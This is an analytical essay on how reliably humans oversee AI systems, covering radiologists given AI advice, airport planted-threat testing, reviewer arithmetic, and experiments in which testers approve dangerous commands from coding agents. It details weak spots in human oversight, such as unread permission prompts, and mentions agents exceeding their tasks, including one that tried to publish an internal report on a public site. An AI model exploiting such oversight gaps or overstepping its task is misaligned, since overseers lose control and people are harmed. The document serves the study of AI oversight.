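Breast screening sets conditions on the radiologists who read mammograms. US federal rules require them to read at least 960 mammograms every two years to remain qualified, while England's screening programme expects 5,000 a year. Volume is only a rough guide to skill, because a radiologist can read thousands of images badly. British screening readers also interpret test sets with known answers, which measure performance more directly.

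A minimum volume also limits how many people can be overseers. If a clinic screens 9,000 women a year and two radiologists read each mammogram, there are 18,000 readings, enough for three people to do 5,000 each. If AI reduced the readings by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, there would be about 10,000, enough for only two. The clinic would then have to lower the minimum, share readers with other clinics, or rely on fewer people. Test cases might help replace the lost practice, but readers would know they were being tested.

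Airports avoid that problem by planting tests in real work. Software known as threat image projection inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The machine then tells the screener that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it. Managers get a miss rate for each screener and can retrain those who do badly. The planted images also make threats less rare, which gives screeners a reason to keep looking. EU rules also normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of reviewing images before a break from the screen.

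This is the best answer to the objection about compliance, because it measures whether people catch what they are supposed to catch. An employer could do the same with a coding agent by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking command that can't run and recording who approves it. But the planted commands have to resemble the agent's real errors, because developers who learn to spot an obvious attempt to delete a database may still approve an agent's mistaken use of a colleague's credentials.

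Software teams more often set conditions on who approves changes. Hosting services such as GitHub can block a change to the code until a set number of people have approved it. The team can require one of them to be a listed owner of the affected files, and can cancel existing approvals if the code later changes. These rules stop people from approving their own work or skipping review, but a reviewer can still approve a thousand lines in ten seconds.

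Limiting alerts addresses one cause of inattention. Under a widely used British guide for industrial plants, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The lower rate comes to 48 alarms in an eight-hour day. A developer who gets 200 permission prompts a day would be well over that, though a prompt may take less work than a plant alarm. If the employer limited prompts to 48, the agent could run the other 152 commands in an isolated copy of the system, or an automatic check could decide whether to allow them. The limit would make the developer a safer overseer of the 48 commands, but human supervision would deserve no credit for the safety of the other 152.

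### When a second reviewer adds little

Requiring two people to approve something is a popular condition, and by simple arithmetic it looks very effective. If an employer draws two overseers independently from the example population, the share of dangerous errors that both miss will be 12.5% of 12.5%, or about 1.6%.

But reviewers are often alike. Two radiologists on the same night shift may be equally tired, and two developers on one team face the same deadline. A developer who gets to choose the reviewer may pick someone who approves quickly. Suppose both reviewers always come from the same group. Nine tenths of the errors go to an attentive pair, which misses 5% of 5%, and the rest go to an inattentive pair, which misses 80% of 80%. Together they miss

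0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.80² = 0.066

or 6.6%, about four times as many as the independent pair. More generally, two reviewers of the same type miss

m̄² + Var(m)

where m̄ is the average miss rate and Var(m) is the variance in miss rates between overseers. In this population the variance is 0.051 and m̄² is 0.016, so differences between people account for most of the errors that get past both.

| Who reviews | Dangerous errors missed |
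|---|---|
| One person, drawn at random | 12.5% |
| Two people of the same type | 6.6% |
| One attentive person | 5% |
| Two people, drawn independently | 1.6% |
| One attentive person and one drawn at random | 0.6% |

One attentive reviewer is better than two who share the same habits. Even the lower figures in the table may be too optimistic, because they are calculated as if every error were equally easy to notice. If attentive reviewers miss 5% of errors because those errors depend on a file that the review doesn't show, a second attentive reviewer will miss the same 5%.

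Like an AI backup, a second reviewer can add nothing if people check less carefully because somebody else is checking. An employer can reduce this risk by having reviewers work without seeing each other's decisions and by planting errors separately for each of them.

The cheapest improvement may be to make sure that at least one reviewer in each pair is attentive. If the other is still drawn at random, the pair misses 0.6%, less than half the rate for two reviewers drawn independently. The employer has to know which reviewers are attentive to apply this rule.

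## How much overseers differ, and whether the weak ones can be found in advance

How much the rival standards disagree also depends on whether an employer can tell who is attentive. If everyone misses the same share of dangerous errors, a limit on the tail gives the same verdict as a limit on the average. If a few people miss far more than the rest and the employer can identify them, it can train or exclude them, as supporters of conditions on overseers hope. The problem is harder when people differ widely and nobody can tell who is attentive, because staffing rules can't then target the inattentive ones. The maker has to design for the worst overseers or claim little safety benefit from supervision.

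Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can show the same images to many people.

### The study of 140 radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how much the effect of AI varies from one radiologist to another. The 140 participants read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients and gave a probability, from 0 to 100, for each of 15 findings such as pneumonia or a fractured rib. For some readings they also saw an AI model's probabilities. 107 participants worked for companies that read scans remotely, and each read 30 cases with the AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases with and without the AI, in sessions two weeks apart. The reference answer was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced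 chest specialists. A radiologist's error was the distance between their probability and the reference, and the gain from AI was how much that error fell.

The average gain from AI was less than a tenth of a point, but the effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. Without AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect varied much more on the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

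Those who got worse did not necessarily miss more disease. Averaged across the findings, sensitivity, the share of diseased cases caught, rose by 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points. The change in specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. So even the people the AI helped least generally caught more disease with it, but some of them also raised more false alarms.

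### Separating real differences from chance

To stop chance from exaggerating the differences between people, Yu and colleagues used shrinkage, also called the empirical Bayes method, which moves each person's score towards the group average. Scores based on little or noisy evidence move furthest. The formula is

estimate = average + B × (observed score − average), with B = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σᵣ²)

where σ₀² is the variance of the true effects between people and σᵣ² is the noise in one person's score. To find σ₀², analysts take the variance of the observed scores and subtract the average noise.

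Suppose the average gain is zero, true gains have a standard deviation of one point, and a radiologist appears to gain three points. If the standard error of that score is one point, B is 0.5 and the estimated gain is 1.5 points. If the standard error is two points, B is 0.2 and the estimated gain is 0.6 points. The radiologist may really gain three points, but the score is more likely due to a lucky run of cases.

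Shrinkage matters when researchers sort people by their results, because splitting any group at its median produces a better half and a worse half, even if the AI affects everyone identically. After shrinkage, the better half of Yu and colleagues' radiologists still gained 0.47 points on average and the worse half lost 0.36. If the AI had affected them all equally, shrinkage would have pulled nearly all the estimates to the same value.

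Shrunken estimates vary less than the true values, so a careless overseer with only a few readings will look fairly ordinary. Shrinkage is good for estimating how much a population varies, but a regulator shouldn't use it to conclude that nobody in the population is dangerous.

### Predicting who benefits

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would gain, using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools. None of the three worked, alone or together. When all three were combined in one model, the half predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and the other half gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated the halves by 0.83 points. Given the uncertainty, the true gap between the predicted halves could be about 0.4 points, so these characteristics are poor predictors but not necessarily useless.

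Radiologists' skill without AI also failed to predict how much they gained from using it. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship when they measured skill and gain on the same cases, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on some cases and gain on others. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who does unusually badly on some unaided cases through bad luck will probably do better on the next set, with or without AI. That improvement then looks like a benefit of AI for weak readers.

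However, radiologists who read scans well without AI usually read them well with it too. An employer who wants accurate radiologists can therefore learn a lot from an ordinary skill test, even though the test doesn't reveal who will benefit from the software. For safety, a radiologist's final accuracy matters more than how much the software improves it.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment with all 227 available radiologists and added a measure of calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more, and among equally accurate ones, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Calibration had no visible relationship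 with the gain until Martin took accuracy into account, because more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated and the two effects partly cancelled out.

This is a plausible lead, since people who know when they are unsure know better when to take advice. But it comes from the same data, and the test was not preregistered. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, both relationships pointed the same way, but neither was statistically significant. An employer also couldn't simply use the result to choose the people who gain most, because that would favour the less accurate readers.

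Both analyses average over all the AI's predictions, most of which were good, so neither measures miss rates. When the AI's probability was more than 80 points from the reference, the radiologists' error was about 17 points greater with AI than without. But there were only 371 such readings, fewer than three per radiologist, which is too few to rank 140 people. To learn who catches an AI system's mistakes, researchers have to insert some deliberately.

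### Experiments with planted wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last two columns cover only the mammograms with wrong AI ratings. They compare how much the radiologists' scores varied with how much they would vary by chance alone if everyone in a group were equally good and all 12 images equally hard.

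| Experience | AI right | AI wrong | Standard deviation between readers | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 14.0 points | 11.5 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 11.6 points | 12.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 9.1 points | 14.4 points |

Wrong ratings misled all three groups. Experience helped, but a hospital that used only very experienced readers would still get the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Within each group, readers differed about as much as chance would produce with 12 images each. So the experiment is good evidence that experience matters, but almost none on whether some experienced radiologists resist bad advice better than others.

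The figures shouldn't be read as hospital miss rates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. Few real tools would be wrong on 30% of images. Readers might be less suspicious of a better tool, or might have learned which mistakes it tends to make.

In more recent experiments, newcomers were again easily misled, but experienced readers were less affected. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without a commercial tool that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The tool made at least one false mark on half the scans. Without the tool, inexperienced readers were certain that 63% of the falsely marked places were normal. With it, this fell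 to 23%. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually sceptical specialist could have changed the results.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77% to 45% among early trainees, but only from 91% to 89% among advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. When the AI understated the risk of a cancer, early trainees' share of correct decisions fell from 92% to 48%. Such errors are more dangerous than false alarms, which were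 the only kind Kim and colleagues tested. But reading a description of a lump is easier than finding one in an image, so the advanced trainees might have done worse with real mammograms.

Students were also more vulnerable to wrong AI feedback in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 among all participants.

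These results may seem to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that experience does not predict the benefit of AI. One explanation is that inexperienced readers gain more when the AI is right and lose more when it is wrong, and an average over both cases can hide this. In Kim and colleagues' study, the inexperienced readers caught 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the share of healthy patients they cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although that drop could be due to chance. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, also notes that the gains and risks are concentrated among junior readers. In addition, Yu and colleagues' participants were qualified radiologists, half of whom had more than about six years' experience, so the study included few beginners.

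An employer can therefore use training level as a crude filter to keep beginners from supervising alone. Years of experience are much less useful for telling qualified people apart.

### Radiologists who reject the AI's findings

Overseers also differ in ordinary hospital work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks a large US health system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Some radiologists rejected half of them and others almost none, and a wide spread remained after five years.

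As in the experiment on chest X-rays, neither experience nor the number of scans a radiologist read predicted this behaviour. Women rejected 11.6% of the flagged scans and men 18.0%, but with so many comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists rejected slightly fewer flags at night than by day, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

Chance probably explains much of the spread in rejection rates. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of seven, and the software flagged about one scan in nine, so they typically had one flagged scan or none. A radiologist with one flagged scan can only have a rejection rate of 0% or 100%. Shrinkage would pull these extreme rates towards the average and show how much of the spread reflects real differences between radiologists.

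Rejecting a flag is also different from missing an error. An excellent radiologist may reject half the flags because many are false, while one who accepts them all may have stopped checking them. The decline in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good tool or that they became complacent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues would need to know which flags were correct to tell these explanations apart.

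Overall accuracy can be equally misleading, because it can rank a person who provides no oversight above one who does. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time. A person who accepts all its answers is also right 95% of the time but catches none of its errors. Another person corrects half the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers, and ends up right 92.75% of the time.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 65,840 answers from an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people judged the tone of texts or solved logic problems, some with AI advice. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. In some tasks, people varied nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. A person's accuracy may therefore change a lot when they move to an AI system that makes more mistakes.

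In a second dataset, 667 people answered questions alone and then in conversation with an AI model. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with AI was unrelated to how well they worked alone. Testing people without the AI is therefore useful but can't replace testing them with it.

### Why one planted error per person is not enough

Giving each overseer one seeded error provides an estimate of the average miss rate but doesn't show how much overseers differ. If 12.5% of overseers miss the error, they could all have a miss rate of 12.5%, or a tenth of them could miss 80% of errors while the rest miss 5%. Anthropic's coding experiment had this limitation because it gave each tester only one dangerous command.

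A second seeded error for each person separates the two possibilities. If m is a person's miss rate, and a lapse on one error has no effect on the chance of a lapse on the other, that person misses both with probability m². Averaged over everyone,

share who miss both = m̄² + Var(m)

as for two reviewers of the same type. The tester knows the average miss rate, m̄, from the single misses and can subtract its square to get the variance between people, Var(m).

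| Result of two seeded errors | Everyone misses 12.5% | A tenth miss 80%, the rest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed both | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Missed one | 21.9% | 11.8% |
| Caught both | 76.6% | 81.6% |

A small test can detect a difference this big. With 100 people, five or more double misses would occur only about 2% of the time if everyone were alike, but about 80% of the time in the mixed population.

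In the mixed population, two errors are also enough to identify most of the weak overseers. About 97% of the people who miss both belong to the inattentive group. But an employer who excluded only those people would keep the 36% of the inattentive group who catch at least one error.

Testing each person on two errors can show the variance in miss rates, but not the shape of the tail. The two-error results would be the same as in the right-hand column if about 6% of people missed every error and the rest missed about 7% of errors, but the worst tenth would then miss about 65% of errors instead of 80%. A third error would help distinguish the two populations, because 6.2% of people would miss all three in this one, compared with 5.1% in the right-hand column's. Detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of people.

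The calculation also depends on lapses being otherwise independent. If both errors come up in the same half-hour, a usually attentive person may miss both because they are tired. If the tester reveals the first error immediately, the person may be more careful with the second. And if some people get two hard errors while others get two easy ones, the results will suggest that people differ even if they don't. The tester can avoid the last problem by assigning errors at random.

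Because tiredness comes and goes, an employer can tell whether it needs different people or better breaks by comparing errors planted close together with errors planted far apart. If everyone lapses for a tenth of the time, as in the earlier example, overseers would miss both errors in 6.6% of pairs planted within the same spell, but in only 1.6% of pairs planted weeks apart. If a tenth of people are permanently inattentive, the share is 6.6% in both cases.

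### What repeated tests have found

Airports have far more experience with repeated tests than hospitals or software companies do. In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images of weapons and other threats that 728 baggage screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. This is the same quantity as B in the shrinkage formula. If r is the reliability of one test, a test k times as long has reliability

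kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, screeners needed 93 planted images each to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. By the last half-year, when they caught more of the images and differed less, they needed 189. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. A reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images per person in the last half-year, more than any screener saw.

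In the 5%/80% population, three planted errors would be enough for a reliability of 0.7. The airport needed many more because its screeners differed much less. If they caught 85% of the images on average, the figures for the first half-year imply that their true hit rates had a standard deviation of between five and six points, compared with about 22 in the 5%/80% population. If those hit rates were normally distributed, the worst tenth of screeners would miss about 25% of threats, compared with an average of 15%. That difference is real, but it is too small for a few people to cause most of the harm.

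But airport screeners are an unusually uniform group. Airports select, train and certify them, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a set threshold. Nobody does this for people who buy a car with Level 2 automation, so drivers could easily differ more from one another than screeners do. The airport figures suggest what a population of overseers might look like after an employer has enforced such requirements for years.

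Planted images also help predict real performance. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners caught a smaller share of real items than of planted ones, so the planted images were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many threats get through.

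British breast screening gives a similar but weaker result. All readers must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that tests them on 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared the test scores of 447 readers with their results in real screening over three years. Readers who both missed more cancers and raised more false alarms in real screening had lower test scores. But dividing readers into four groups by their real performance accounts for only about 4% of the variation in their scores, possibly because 60 cases are too few, so a hospital could not rely on the test alone to find its weakest readers.

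Questionnaires are a cheap way to try to identify weak overseers in advance. *XRIndex* (Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues, 2015) found that people who described themselves as attentive to detail were better at spotting threats in X-rays of hand luggage. But the participants had no experience of the work, and job applicants have a reason to exaggerate how careful they are.

### A study that would settle the question

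Researchers would need to plant varied errors in people's ordinary work with an AI system, many times per person, over at least several months. In radiology, they could add archived scans with wrong AI marks to a reader's list and reveal each one as soon as the reader had signed it off, so that no patient's treatment depended on the result. Waiting for natural errors would take too long. Even in the MASAI trial, the sixteen radiologists found only about 21 cancers each in the AI group, and the software had marked many of those correctly. For drivers, researchers would need simulators or test tracks, perhaps alongside records of how often each driver loses access to the system for inattention.

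They should then publish anonymous results for each overseer, including how many errors were planted, how many the overseer missed and when, and how often the overseer objected to correct output. Publishing only a mean with a confidence interval would leave out the individual differences that the dispute is about.

If the same few people kept missing errors planted weeks apart, employers could identify the weak overseers in advance. But if the misses came in clusters that moved from person to person, no overseer would be consistently weak, and the system's maker would have to reduce the lapses or build a system that is safe during them.

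## Whether people catch errors from a system that is almost always right

Identifying the attentive overseers is useful only if some overseers are attentive. In the earlier example, letting only the attentive group supervise cuts harm by 60%. But suppose the best tenth of overseers miss 75% of errors and everyone else misses 87%. Even if an employer identified that tenth perfectly and let only them supervise, harm would fall by only about 13%. Supervision would deserve little credit under either the average standard or the tail standard.

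A system good enough to sell is right nearly every time, so we need to know how people behave when errors are rare. The best recent evidence comes from studies of coding agents, because researchers can plant a bad command or a flawed function without hurting anyone.

### One dangerous command per tester

In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The automatic check screened the same commands.

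The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89.0%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Those four numbers determine the rest:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

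If either one could stop a command, the two together would have stopped

(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

so adding the person to the machine raises detection by about half a percentage point. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were apparently harder for both. This overlap is not the main reason the person adds so little, though. If the testers' misses had been independent of the machine's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six, and the combined figure would still be only 90.5%. People who catch one error in seven can't add much to a check that catches eight in nine.

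Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. Even if a rest break restored them completely, they would still approve about 83% of dangerous commands. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

The experiment has other limits. Testers had no codebase of their own to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage, so developers at work might do better. They might also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's mistake often looks like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic also sells the product, and its announcement promotes the automatic mode partly as a way to get more work done. Each tester had only one trial, so the results can't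 show how much the testers differed.

There is also some evidence that people catch real errors. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions from its own staff's sessions, partly from cases in which an employee had refused the command. The automatic check would have allowed about nine of the 52. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those nine an employee had stopped, which would be a better measure of the value of human approval than the overall catch rate.

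### Rare errors and unread prompts

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in people labelling examples. As targets became more common, miss rates fell and false alarms rose. In one condition, where a tenth of the cases contained targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

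Pooling people's judgements didn't lower the miss rate in that condition, although it helped in nearly all the others. This is because a majority vote doesn't help when each person is more likely to miss a target than to catch it. If three people each miss 60% of targets independently, the group misses about 65% by majority vote, but only 22% if one objection is enough. A team that expects dangerous commands to be rare should therefore let any one reviewer block a command, and accept more false alarms.

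Part of the rarity effect is probably a sensible reluctance to object, as in the detection model described earlier. But reluctance alone doesn't easily explain a catch rate of 13.6%. Take a checker who is as reluctant as the users of Anthropic's agent, refusing 3% of harmless commands, but who can tell harmless from dangerous commands fairly well, with a sensitivity d′ of 2. That checker would catch

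Φ(2 + Φ⁻¹(0.03)) = Φ(2 − 1.88) ≈ 0.55

or 55% of the dangerous commands. A checker who refused only 1% of harmless ones would still catch 37%. To get down to 13.6% with the 3% refusal rate, d′ has to be about 0.8, which is very low for commands that are clearly dangerous. The 3% comes from ordinary users and the 13.6% from paid testers, so this is a rough comparison. Still, the likeliest explanation is that most testers weren't reading most prompts. Teaching them to recognise a dangerous command would not have helped much.

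In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), people supervised a car that steered itself, and some hit an obstacle even though they were watching the road. They may have expected the car to avoid it. If so, the rarity of failures affects how drivers respond to a hazard as well as whether they notice it.

### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. These rates depend on how often the agent is right as well as on how carefully people check, so neither number alone shows that people are careless with prompts or careful with plans. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of them. An earlier post from Anthropic put the approval rate for prompts at 93%, and the rise to 97% could mean that agents improved or that people stopped reading the prompts.

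Rejecting a plan may have little to do with danger either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot all three of the most common problems in a plan, and rejecting it lets them redirect the agent with little effort before the work starts.

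But the way an agent words its request probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that plans and diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file will change, give people the most information. Most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that didn't tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and even a developer who reads the whole prompt can't tell from it whether that code is safe.

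Wu and colleagues' survey fits this explanation. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Diffs may give them something concrete to check, or careful developers may both inspect diffs and review risky actions. The answers are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and suspiciously fast responses.

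Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavier users hear of more problems and also approve more. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were less careful than the rest about six of the seven types of action.

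An experiment could test how much wording matters by showing some people a dangerous command as a raw line of code and others a sentence about its effect, such as that it will delete 2,000 files with no backup. If the sentence raised the catch rate from 14% to 60%, much of the failure in Anthropic's experiment would be due to the prompt's wording, which the maker can fix. Better plans would help less, because dangerous actions often aren't in the plan. For example, the agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public site did so only after its first upload had failed.

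### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

People have more information when they review finished code, and they do better, though still not well. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarises an early Stanford study by Perry and colleagues (2022–23), in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Both the assistants and how people use them have since changed too much for these results to describe current use.

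In *Looks Fine to Me*, two of each participant's six tasks contained a silent defect, which passed the visible checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants caught 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The instructions had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

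Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. A team that let only advanced programmers review would cut its misses from 61% to 43%. That is worth doing, but it is far from enough to give human review full credit. Only seven participants were advanced, so their true rate could be much lower or higher. Experience with coding agents didn't predict success.

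People also caught more defects in the second half of the session (51%, up from 28%), after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, so feedback may help train reviewers. When a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24, but when one correct task came in between, they caught only one of 11. If a single correct result is enough to undo the extra care that follows a failure, people who use a reliable agent will rarely be that careful. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

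An older experiment suggests how many problems developers find when reviewing is their only task. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review the programs. Working without AI, the developers found a median of half the planted problems. Years of programming experience made no significant difference.

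| | What people checked | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Short programs they had been asked to review | One to seven in every program | 50% (median) |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | An agent's solutions to programming tasks | A silent defect in two tasks of six | 39% |
| Anthropic | Permission prompts | One dangerous command in a session | 14% |

Reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors as errors became rarer and as checking became a smaller part of their job. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the drop comes from rarity. Reviewers in the upper rows missed half or more of the errors, even though they were fresh, had reason to expect errors, and had plenty to find.

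Some flaws are harder to catch because nobody mentioned the requirement. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems that the task description hadn't raised. One saw immediately that the AI's code accepted any user identity sent with a request, which let anyone change another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with vulnerable code.

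### AI tools that help reviewers

Tufano and colleagues found that an AI reviewer could narrow what developers looked at when reviewing code. In one part of their experiment, developers started from a review by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. Their final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as without AI. They kept most of GPT-4's comments, concentrated on the lines it had marked and found few of the remaining problems. They saved no time, even when given a review presented as AI-written that listed every planted problem, because they still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own.

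GPT-4 is now several generations old, and AI reviewers have become much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests them on bugs from real pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after the merge.

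These figures allow a comparison with permission prompts. Of the 143 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the machine missed six, or 4%. Of the bugs that human reviewers caught, the best AI reviewer missed 20%. Suppose that human reviewers find half of all the bugs that eventually come to light, as they did with the planted problems. The AI alone would then miss

0.5 × 20.4% + 0.5 × 35.8% = 28.1%

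and the person and the AI together would miss only the second part, 17.9%. Adding the person removes more than a third of the misses that remain, compared with about a twentieth for permission prompts. The 50% is an assumption, and no benchmark built from known bugs can count those that nobody ever found. The calculation also assumes that seeing the AI's comments doesn't make the reviewer look less widely, which is exactly what happened with GPT-4. Even so, human supervision seems to deserve considerably more credit in code review than in command approval.

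Studies disagree on whether AI assistance lengthens or shortens code review. In a randomised trial in late 2024, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at the code when shown AI-written fixes based on their comments, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when only the code's author saw the fixes by default. *DeputyDev* (2025), by contrast, reports shorter reviews in a trial of its own AI review tool with more than 200 engineers. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reductions as 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. These results are weak evidence about safety without a count of missed errors, because reviews also get shorter when reviewers stop reading the code.

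In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing code that people had written. Participants looked longer at code labelled as the work of an AI tool, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure whether anyone found them.

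### More code for each reviewer

In ordinary work, reviewers also have more code to review than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

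The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, but reviewers commented on more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, but they probably read a smaller share of these carefully when there are twice as many.

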